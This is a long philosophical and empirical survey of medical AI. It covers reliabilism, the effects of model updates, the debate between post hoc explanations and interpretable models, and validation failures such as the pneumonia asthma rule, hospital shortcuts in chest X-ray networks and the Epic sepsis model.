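In a hypothetical case, an oncologist settles on 180 mg for a patient and then sees that dose-AI recommends 140 mg. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, takes computational reliabilism to imply that she should follow whichever is more reliable, her own judgment or dose-AI. He objects that people often can't tell which is more reliable, because the answer may depend on which patients they compare.

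| Patients compared | Oncologists right | Dose-AI right |
|---|---|---|
| All patients in the country | 92% | 94% |
| All patients at this hospital | 93% | 90% |
| Patients with kidney disease in the country | 85% | 91% |
| Patients with kidney disease at this hospital | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

A patient with kidney disease at this hospital belongs to all four groups. The last group resembles her most closely, but a difference of one patient in 12 is almost no evidence. The larger groups provide better evidence, but about people less like her, and they support different conclusions. Hatherley sees no obvious reason to prefer one level of comparison to the others. He also thinks that AI systems have rarely, if ever, proved more reliable than human experts. New trials could overturn that claim, but they would not settle which level of comparison to use.

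A hospital choosing between two human specialists could face the same table, so the problem isn't special to black boxes. A reliabilist can also deny that the oncologist must defer to anyone. Following Ferrario and colleagues, the hospital could measure the reliability of a whole procedure, such as one where a second oncologist reviews every dose on which the first oncologist and dose-AI differ by more than 20%. If the procedure has a good record, patients can trust its results even if no one has established whether doctors or dose-AI are better. But its record could also differ between groups, so the hospital would still need to choose a level of comparison.

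### Updates

Goldman's espresso drinker benefits from a reliable machine only as long as she keeps it. Makers of medical AI often update their systems because performance declines as patients, equipment and record-keeping change. Hatherley points out that even a small update can greatly alter a system's behaviour, and changing only the order of the training data can produce a substantially different model. If two hospitals each retrain dose-AI on their own patients, they may end up with two different systems under the same name, and neither could then safely rely on the other's results.

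Doctors learn from experience when to accept a program's advice and when to overrule it, and an update can disrupt what they have learned even when it makes the program more accurate. Hatherley cites research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that this kind of disruption made people and machines together perform much worse until the users adjusted. The researchers also proposed a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right.

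Suppose the old dose-AI was right for 920 of 1,000 patients and the new one is right for 940. The new version corrects 66 of the old one's 80 errors but makes 46 new ones, so its compatibility score is 874 out of 920, or 95%. An accuracy test would show the improvement from 92% to 94%, but not that 46 of the 60 remaining errors are in cases where doctors had learned that they could trust the AI.

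Even experts can't say why the new version treats a patient differently from the old one, a further problem that Hatherley calls "update opacity". Ordinary post hoc explanations don't help much, because each describes a single version. Developers could build explanations that compare versions, but these would still be approximations and would give busy doctors more to read. They could also publish a summary of each update, though a general description may not help a doctor with a particular patient.

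Human experts change their minds too, so Hatherley considers whether he is holding machines to a double standard. He replies that a human colleague can answer questions and affects far fewer patients than a widely used program does.

Computational reliabilism can accommodate much of this. Ferrario and colleagues already include version control and telling users about changes among their indicators. A hospital could also run both versions of dose-AI on the same past cases before switching, and show its doctors the patients for whom the recommended doses differ. The doctors would then have some experience of the new version before they had to decide when to overrule it, even if nobody could explain why its recommendations had changed.

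## The case for explanations and interpretable models

London and the reliabilists argue that an opaque system's track record can give a doctor good reason to believe its output. Sune Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, accepts much of this but denies that such a reason is always enough to justify using the output in a decision about a patient.

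### Sune Holm on shared decisions

On the Validation View, a clinician may use a system's output if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, she may use a black box's output only if she also has a post hoc explanation that lets her understand why the system produced that output. Defenders of the Explanation View can therefore demand thorough validation too, and deny only that it is enough.

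Sune Holm bases his case on evidence-based medicine, which London's side also appeals to. He argues that, properly understood, it requires doctors to combine the best research evidence with their own expertise and the patient's values. Doctors try to respect those values through shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient exchange information and deliberate together until the patient has an informed preference.

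Sune Holm borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch. An opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. It also lists the likely side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it predicts that this operation will work better than the alternatives. Holm thinks she lacks something she needs for an informed choice.

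He grants that validation may give the doctor good reason to think the system is right, and that in some cases she may defer to it. But he claims that decisions governed by shared decision-making require more. This claim is narrower than the Explanation View as he first states it, which covers every use of a black box in medical decisions.

The woman in the example needs more information, but not all of it has to be an explanation of the output. Suppose the system predicts that 93% of women like her will be alive in ten years if they have both breasts removed, and 92% if they have a smaller operation with radiotherapy. Many women would choose the smaller operation once they knew this. A validated black box could supply both figures without anyone knowing how it calculated them. If an explanation also showed that the system had relied on an inherited mutation, the doctor could check the genetic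 test and discuss what the mutation meant for the healthy breast.

Grote also values shared decisions but doubts that patients need explanations of individual outputs. He thinks interpreting charts and statistical summaries would burden patients too much, and would prefer that the doctor explain in general terms how the system works.

Like Durán and Jongsma, Sune Holm holds that a prediction alone can't settle what to do. For example, the treatment with the best average result might conflict with the patient's religious beliefs. But the same is true of a drug trial or a CURB65 score, so this gives no special reason to demand explanations of black boxes.

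### Are post hoc explanations good enough?

The Explanation View would be of little use if the available explanations were worthless, and Sune Holm answers two criticisms of them. The first, which critics call the interpretability gap, is that a heat map doesn't show which features in the highlighted area affected the network's output, so a doctor is likely to assume they were the ones she would have noticed. Holm replies that developers can add text naming the features that mattered, in as much detail as the reader needs.

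The second criticism is that post hoc methods produce plausible rationales that may have nothing to do with the network's calculation. A caption saying "ragged edge, lower left" helps only if the network responded to the ragged edge. Sune Holm compares such explanations with the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that take up no space and don't attract each other. Real molecules take up space and attract each other, yet the law helps people understand why the air in a sealed tin presses harder on the sides as it warms. A simplified account of a network could likewise be useful without being completely faithful.

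The comparison holds for explanations that leave out detail, but not for those that name the wrong cause. In Rudin's example of the second kind, the news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to reproduce the COMPAS scores for defendants, found that its model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race could match many of the scores even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions", because they describe patterns in the outputs, not how the system produced them.

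Physicists also know roughly when the gas law fails, because they have compared it with measurements of real gases. Sune Holm agrees that explanation methods should meet the standards of well-tested scientific models. He says it is too early to assume they never will, though he doesn't claim that they already do.

### Explanation as a means of control

Cinà and colleagues give a different reason for wanting explanations. A hospital system can quickly start using AI on very large numbers of patients. The software may treat some groups worse than others, become less reliable when the incoming data change, or rely on correlations that aren't causal. They think these risks call for closer human oversight than most medical tools need, on top of thorough testing.

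Explanations are most useful for oversight when each input means something to the doctor on its own, as an entry in a patient's record usually does and a single pixel of an X-ray does not. Suppose a program predicts that a patient is unlikely to have complications after surgery, and the explanation lists a normal white-cell count as a main reason. A surgeon who knows that the blood sample was taken before the patient developed a fever may disregard the prediction. Cinà and colleagues compare this with ordinary diagnosis, where a scan may suggest an infected mass while blood tests show no sign of infection, and the doctor has to weigh one against the other.

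Several such doubts can point to a fault in the whole system. For example, doctors might keep seeing "few previous hospital visits" as a reason for a low risk score. Healthy people make few visits, but so do people who live far from a hospital or can't afford to go. The developers would then know to check whether the program underestimates the risk for those patients. Cathy O'Neil's method of counting outcomes could also reveal the harm, but only if the auditor thought to separate those patients from the rest.

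Explanations could also improve trials. Researchers could use them to discard implausible models beforehand and to learn which patient characteristics a model relies on, so that they can balance those characteristics between the two arms of the trial.

Cinà and colleagues concede to critics that different explanation methods can disagree about the same output, that people can manipulate some of them, and that users readily believe explanations that fit their existing views. They reply that researchers also misuse p-values, the standard measure of statistical significance, but nobody concludes that significance testing should be abandoned. They see better training as the remedy in both cases. But a statistician can check a p-value by recalculating it, whereas Cinà and colleagues accept that there is no obvious true answer to check an explanation against. They don't think the methods are mature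 enough for guidelines to require any particular one, and they recommend a simple interpretable model wherever possible.

### When doctors heed the weaker model more

Hatherley and colleagues argue against London that a more accurate model can help fewer patients if doctors ignore it. In the earlier screening example, there are 600 cancers among 100,000 women, and both models have a specificity of 92%. Suppose that doctors act on 60% of the black box's alarms and 80% of the interpretable model's. All these figures are invented.

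| | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 540 | 510 |
| Share of alarms heeded | 60% | 80% |
| Cancers followed up | 324 | 408 |
| False alarms | 7,952 | 7,952 |
| False alarms followed up | 4,771 | 6,362 |

The interpretable model gets 84 more women with cancer to the next stage of care. It also sends about 1,590 more healthy women for further tests, because in this example doctors act on true and false alarms at the same rate. Doctors would avoid those extra tests if understanding the model helped them tell true alarms from false ones.

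The black box would again do better if doctors acted on more than about 76% of its alarms. A hospital might reach that rate by training its doctors or showing them the results of a good trial. Experiments and trials are needed to find out whether doctors do ignore opaque tools this often, and whether explanations change their behaviour.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that designers have reason to cater to doctors' preference for models they understand, even if it is only a prejudice, because a tool that doctors won't use can't help patients. This practical reason would no longer apply if doctors changed their minds. Hatherley and colleagues also argue that the preference may be justified, because accuracy is only one of many things that determine whether patients benefit. Others include what insurers will pay for, how courts assign liability, and how well doctors reason with probabilities.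 But these would affect an interpretable model too, so not all of them count in its favour.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems could bring substantial benefits in medicine. They also assume for most of their argument that interpretability reduces accuracy somewhat, though they note that Rudin disputes this.

### Rudin's challenge to the trade-off

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain black boxes after the fact. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and wrote in her original paper that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Her position would be hard to defend if interpretable models missed many more cancers than black boxes do.

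One of her examples is a set of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. A machine-learning program called CORELS produced it from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that they are about as accurate on the same data as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. A short model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

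COMPAS is a weak test of Rudin's general claim. She says that experts designed it without standard machine learning and that people could probably follow it if the company published it. Matching COMPAS therefore doesn't show that three rules can match a deep network. Rudin has stronger evidence from studies of reoffending, where interpretable and standard machine-learning methods have performed about equally well.

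In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that the model performed as well as the black boxes.

Interpretability can even improve accuracy. Rudin helped predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes from messy records, some from the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the methods her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. But power engineers could understand the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions. By the end, the most accurate models were simple ones.

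### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin explains these results by what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose loss on the training data is below a chosen threshold. If the best model f* has loss L(f*), and we are willing to accept a small extra loss ε, the set contains every model f for which

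L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

Noise tends to make this set large. Suppose two patients have identical records, but only one returns to hospital within a month. No model based only on the records can predict both outcomes correctly. If such cases make 20% the lowest possible error rate, a deep network might reach 20.2% and a short score 20.6%. With 1,000 test patients, the margin of error on each figure is about 2.5 percentage points, so the difference would be hard to detect.

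*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how noisy data leads analysts to simpler models. In noisy data, a very flexible model learns accidental patterns in the training cases and does worse on new ones. When analysts notice this, they switch to a simpler, smaller family of models, where a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best. The researchers confirmed this tendency on 19 datasets.

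The last step in the argument is that a large set of good models is more likely to include a simple one, though this isn't guaranteed. For example, if a wiggly curve predicts the risk of death from a patient's age, and every curve close to it predicts almost as well, a smoother curve can often stay close enough to be both simple and accurate. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves versions of this idea under certain assumptions. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that it is easy to construct cases where the set of good models is extremely small, although most real tables of data seem to have a large one.

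Analysts can roughly estimate the size of the set before they start looking. If several very different methods, such as neural networks, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and logistic regression, perform about equally well, the set is probably large.

The same theory shows why imitating a black box is harder than replacing it. A simple model of patients' outcomes can ignore variations in the network's predictions that reflect only chance, but a model meant to explain the network has to reproduce them, because they are part of what the network does. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* therefore predicts a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy when a model approximates a fixed black box, but not when it is fitted directly to noisy data. A hospital might have no short, faithful explanation of its network and still be able to build a short score that predicts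 outcomes equally well.

### What counts as simple

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy partly because the simple models of his time were too crude. In the usual form of logistic regression, each factor has a linear effect on the risk score, so every extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. This describes reoffending poorly, because the risk falls with age and then levels off.

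A generalised additive model gives each factor a curve instead:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(previous arrests) + f₃(…) + …

Anyone can plot the model's curve for age and see how much age contributes to the prediction at 20 or at 50. Rudin counts such models as simple if they fit on a sheet of paper.

Decision trees and lists of rules have improved as well. Older programs added one condition at a time and never checked whether a completely different set would have been better, so they might use 200 conditions where five would do. Newer ones search for the model with the lowest value of

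error rate + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the amount of accuracy the makers will give up to remove one rule. With λ at 0.01, a list of five rules that is wrong 20% of the time has a value of 0.25, and a list of 12 rules that is wrong 17% of the time has a value of 0.29, so the program chooses the shorter list. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most possible lists, because trying them all would take far too long. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

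Building interpretable models takes more expertise and often more computing than training a black box. Rudin thinks the extra effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could cost someone their liberty or health. She suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. One would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

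London could accept both, since he objects to choosing a less accurate model without showing a compensating benefit. The weaker rule would give him the figures he needs to judge whether any accuracy is lost. The remaining disagreement is largely about how often interpretable models are as accurate as black-box models, which varies with the kind of data.

### Patient records

Researchers have often compared machine learning with logistic regression on tables of ages, test results and diagnoses. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) covers 71 such studies published in 2016 and 2017. The studies were typically small, with a median of 1,250 patients and 19 predictors.

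The review doesn't quite compare opaque models with interpretable ones. Its most common machine-learning method was the classification tree, which people can follow if it is short, while a regression with hundreds of predictors can be too large to follow. A later review of cancer models, *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (2022), describes the evidence from Christodoulou and colleagues as inconclusive and stresses the high risk of bias in the studies. It also cites another review, of five-year breast cancer survival, in which machine learning brought a negligible improvement.

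Newer results are mixed. The table gives AUCs from two reviews and one individual study.

| Prediction | Logistic or other regression | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Poor recovery after a stroke despite reopening the artery | 0.83 on average (range 0.78–0.87) | 0.81 on average (range 0.65–0.98) |
| A leak after stomach cancer surgery | 0.775 | 0.846 |
| Recovery six months after surgery for bleeding around the brain | 0.881 | 0.885 (best method) |

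The stroke figures come from *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025). The averages are close, but the machine-learning models varied much more, probably because many of them were trained on data from few patients. The averages also combine different studies, and in some of the studies that tested both methods on the same patients, machine learning did slightly better.

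Machine learning's clearest lead is in the review of stomach surgery, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026), where it had an AUC of 0.846. But only two machine-learning studies contributed to that figure, and the lead was not statistically significant.

*Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* (2026) warns against reading the third row as a tie. With 78 patients, the study could reliably detect only a difference in AUC of about 0.031 or more between the best and worst methods, and the actual difference was 0.015. The researchers still recommend regression for routine use because it is easier to understand. That is sensible if there is no evidence of a loss in performance, but a difference too small to detect among 78 patients could affect many people across a country.

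Regression also performed well in *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making* (2026), a study of adults taking HIV medication. Regression had the highest AUC of the main models, though the differences were small. The paper notes that more complex methods may need large datasets and extensive tuning to bring substantial gains.

Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well for patient records. None of these studies shows that doctors would generally lose much accuracy by choosing a regression, and a carefully built additive model or score might do better than an ordinary regression. But small studies are poor tests of methods that need a lot of data, so the results don't rule out a benefit from complex models in a database of several million patients. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression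 in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, call for shifting attention from the choice of model to the quality of the data.

### Genes and images

Simple models do less well when there are thousands of measurements, none of which means much alone. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* (2021) argues against Rudin that models people can follow directly cannot solve many real problems. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, share Rudin's aim but concede that hand-calculated scores and short rules may not be accurate enough for complex data such as images or gene activity.

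Advocates of interpretable models suggest building structure into a more powerful model. For example, researchers predicted tumour size by sorting genes into pathways, which are groups of genes that work together in the body. Their program learned how much weight to give each pathway and ignored most of them. It was at least as accurate as a random forest and used far fewer genes. A biologist could see which pathways mattered but couldn't work out a prediction by hand, as a doctor can with CURB65.

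Deep networks are hardest to replace in medical imaging. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language. She attributes this to a lack of noise, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, and a model can keep improving until it is almost never wrong. Not all medical images fit this description. An X-ray may show with near certainty whether a bone is broken, but an image can't show as reliably whether a patient will develop cancer in five years. Her theory implies that simple models should compete better on the second kind of question, but they would still need a way to turn millions of pixels into a few meaningful features.

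One answer is to keep the deep network but make its last steps readable. Rudin describes networks that learn a set of prototypes, which are small parts of training images, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. The network measures how similar parts of a new photograph are to each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds the results. If a bird's head has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 2, and its throat has a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 1, together they add 2.4 points to the score for that species. This sum is part of the calculation that produces the prediction, not an explanation added afterwards. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they came from.

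Prototype networks still use a deep network to calculate similarities. A user can see that the program matched one bird's head to another, but may not be able to tell whether it responded to the shape of the beak, the colour or the lighting. These networks are therefore only partly interpretable, and their success doesn't show that a fully interpretable model could do the same job.

### Grote's doubts

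Grote distinguishes strong interpretability, as in a short decision tree, from moderate interpretability, as in a model that combines a deep network with readable parts. He thinks a regression or decision tree is unlikely to match a deep network that does very well on a clinical task. He is more hopeful about moderate interpretability, but finds little evidence so far that it brings the expected benefits.

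Grote's main example is a network that Alina Barnett and colleagues, including Rudin, built in 2021 to judge whether lumps on mammograms were malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps on some of the training images, and the researchers penalised the network for relying on irrelevant areas. The network compares the edge of a new lump with typical edges it has learned. The radiologists had an AUC of 0.91, and the network's was about 0.07 lower. Grote calls this close, but the network would rank the harmless lump as more suspicious in about seven more of every 100 pairs of a malignant and a harmless lump than the radiologists would.

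He also points out that it was unclear how the system compared with an unrestricted deep network, so no one could tell how much performance, if any, was lost by making it interpretable. No one had shown that its developers could control it better, or that doctors made fewer mistakes with it than with an ordinary network and a heat map. The method also depends on experts knowing what to mark. It suits lumps whose edges radiologists have studied for decades, but would be harder to apply to a disease whose visible signs nobody yet understands.

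The distinction between an interpretable model and an explained black box is also unclear. People call a network interpretable if developers build a map of important areas into its last layers, but they call a similar map added afterwards a post hoc explanation. Grote asks whether building the map in makes it any more faithful or the network any more robust.

Despite these doubts, Grote prefers interpretable models for medicine. Some of the most impressive results on standard test images come from models that have adapted too closely to those images, and a more restricted model might perform more consistently across hospitals. He would rather have a predictable tool than one that excels in some conditions and fails badly in others. He acknowledges that this is partly a value judgment, and that a new kind of network could overturn his argument by clearly outperforming interpretable models.

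## Whether validation finds hidden failures

London, Durán and Jongsma all rely on the premise that testing reveals the failures that would hurt people. Grote's worry about models that do badly on unfamiliar images bears on this premise. A group of pneumonia models from the 1990s is the best-known reason to doubt that testing always reveals such failures.

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02. The project's researchers still decided that the networks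 were too risky to use on patients.

They did so because of a less accurate program that produced readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because these patients usually got intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might therefore have sent asthma patients home, even though their low death rate depended on being admitted.

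The researchers didn't see this rule inside the neural networks, but they inferred that networks trained on the same records must have learned it too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma entry, but they feared that the networks had learned other patterns they couldn't see. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

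Caruana and colleagues later reused data from 14,199 of the patients, about 11% of whom had died. They trained generalised additive models, which fit a separate curve to each factor, on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One version also included ten pairs of factors, such as age combined with cancer.

| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
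| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The most accurate model in this comparison was therefore one that people could read. It again scored asthma as lowering the risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. In the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes the old networks had also learned about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them. Reading its rules had exposed the asthma pattern but not these others, so inspection can also miss dangerous patterns.

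### Why an ordinary test would have passed the model

Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and 20% would die if doctors sent them home. (Both figures are invented.) A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a 5% risk of death. Researchers test it on 1,000 other patients with asthma from the same hospital, who also got intensive care, and about 50 die, so the prediction looks accurate. If someone corrected the model to predict 20%, the same test would make its prediction look four times too high.

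External validation wouldn't reveal the failure if doctors elsewhere also sent people with asthma to intensive care. A prospective study in which the model scored new patients but nobody acted on the scores wouldn't reveal it either, because the patients would still get their usual treatment.

A trial in which doctors followed the scores could reveal the danger, but only by exposing patients to it, and the result might still be easy to miss. Suppose each arm has 2,000 patients, including 100 with asthma. In the arm with usual care, 217 patients die, 5 of whom had asthma. In the other arm, doctors send the patients with asthma home and 20 of them die, bringing total deaths to 232. That difference in total deaths could easily arise by chance. To detect the danger, the researchers would have to compare the patients with asthma separately, and they would need some reason to think of asthma.

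### London's reply

London thinks the score was right about who would die under standard care and wrong only as a guide to who needs treatment. An insurer could use it, and so could a hospital looking for patients who might benefit from more care than they usually get. London adds that this isn't specific to asthma, because every patient's outcome reflects the care that patient received. He takes the case to show that people should use a model only for decisions it has been tested on, not that the model has to be interpretable.

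In the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

London's reply refutes the claim that the model had learned something false. It also exposes a weakness in the repair. An expert can set the weight for asthma to zero or make it positive, but the records don't show the right value because they contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. London's point might therefore be a reason not to use any model trained on these records for admissions, including the readable one.

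London's reply works less well as a defence of relying on tests. The researchers always intended their models to decide whom to admit, but they trained them on deaths under existing care because those were the data they had. Collecting better data would have meant withholding intensive care from people with asthma, which Caruana notes would be unethical. London suggests that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple system would learn how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. But the few patients with asthma who didn't receive intensive care were probably the mildest cases, so the records could still make asthma look safe.

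Under London's rule, a hospital could not have used the score for admissions without a trial, but the rule would not have helped the people planning the trial work out which patients to worry about. Somebody who knew hospital care well might have thought of asthma unprompted, but in this case people noticed the problem from the readable rule.

### Pneumonia or the hospital

The asthma pattern would hold wherever doctors treat asthma the same way. Testing at other hospitals is more likely to expose a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere.

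Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tried this with the same kind of network as CheXNet. They used 158,323 chest X-rays: the 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that Rajpurkar and colleagues had used to train CheXNet, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then measured the AUC of each on images it hadn't seen.

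| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 when the researchers tested it on both together, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when they tested it on each separately. This can happen because AUC is the share of pairs, one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, in which the network ranks the X-ray with pneumonia higher. In the combined test, about 73% of pairs match a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia against an NIH image without it. A program that recognised only the hospital, and always ranked Mount Sinai higher, would get all of these right. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the program would be right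 half the time. Its AUC would be about 0.86, even though it used no information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for a rule of this kind.

They also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps highlighted the corners and the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, though most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

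To test whether networks exploit this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in the share of pneumonia cases at each hospital. When Mount Sinai and NIH both had 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, which made the hospital a better predictor of pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

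External testing showed that the original AUC of 0.931 was inflated, as did the simpler step of reporting each hospital's results separately. Researchers needed the altered training sets to establish why, though the heat maps suggested some of the clues the network could have used. The evidence from Indiana is limited because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, and the AUC of 0.815 could plausibly have been between 0.745 and 0.885. The network trained on both collections did no worse there than the other two, so the combined test had overstated its performance without leading to the wrong choice of network.

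Keeping a model in the hospital that built it doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers found out how the network told them apart only by looking through the images. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

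Some models that rely on misleading patterns will also pass an external test. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show a tube. A network that learned to detect tubes could do well on test X-rays from any hospital. In an emergency department, it might then miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most, because they don't have tubes yet.

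### X-rays and COVID-19

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found both kinds of failure in networks meant to detect COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, several teams had reported high accuracy after taking all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. A network could then use any difference between the sources to tell positives from negatives.

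DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this design, using 408 positive X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negative X-rays from the NIH collection. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Performance also dropped sharply when networks were trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first dataset, even though the Spanish images came from one region.

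The researchers checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the size of the network didn't cause it. The Spanish hospitals had identified COVID-19 by laboratory tests, which might pick up patients whose lungs looked normal. But the drop remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

The team then looked for the shortcuts. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays as positive and positive ones as negative. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also added or removed the markers.

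Because heat maps can be unreliable, DeGrave and colleagues tested these suggestions by altering images. When they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. These changes were far larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

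External testing revealed a problem, and inspection helped identify it. But DeGrave and colleagues argue that external testing may not be enough, and that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both, a network could gain accuracy at both by detecting sex. The difference in patient positioning also appeared in both collections, so even the half of the performance that remained in external testing was partly due to shortcuts.

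This is a strong argument for looking beyond accuracy on new images. It is a weaker argument for requiring people to understand the network, because exchanging markers tests the network's outputs, which anyone who can feed images to a black box can do. The heat maps helped by suggesting what to exchange, though an experienced radiographer might have suggested the markers too.

People also have to look at enough cases. In an article from the team's university department, Janizek warns that a system may seem to work well on a handful of X-rays, with its problems becoming clear only over many (Allen School (2021)). DeGrave says in the same article that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

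### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals had started using the Epic Sepsis Model on patients before independent researchers published a large test of it. The model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies many American hospitals with their records software, kept the model's details secret. The model is a form of logistic regression, so it was opaque because of secrecy rather than complexity. It is still a useful case because the researchers had to judge it by its outputs.

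*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63. At a typical alert setting, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

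Nobody needed to read the formula to discover this. The test required only the scores, the patients' records and an agreed definition of sepsis, so any hospital that had them could have run it before switching on the alerts. Validation found the failure, but years too late for some patients.

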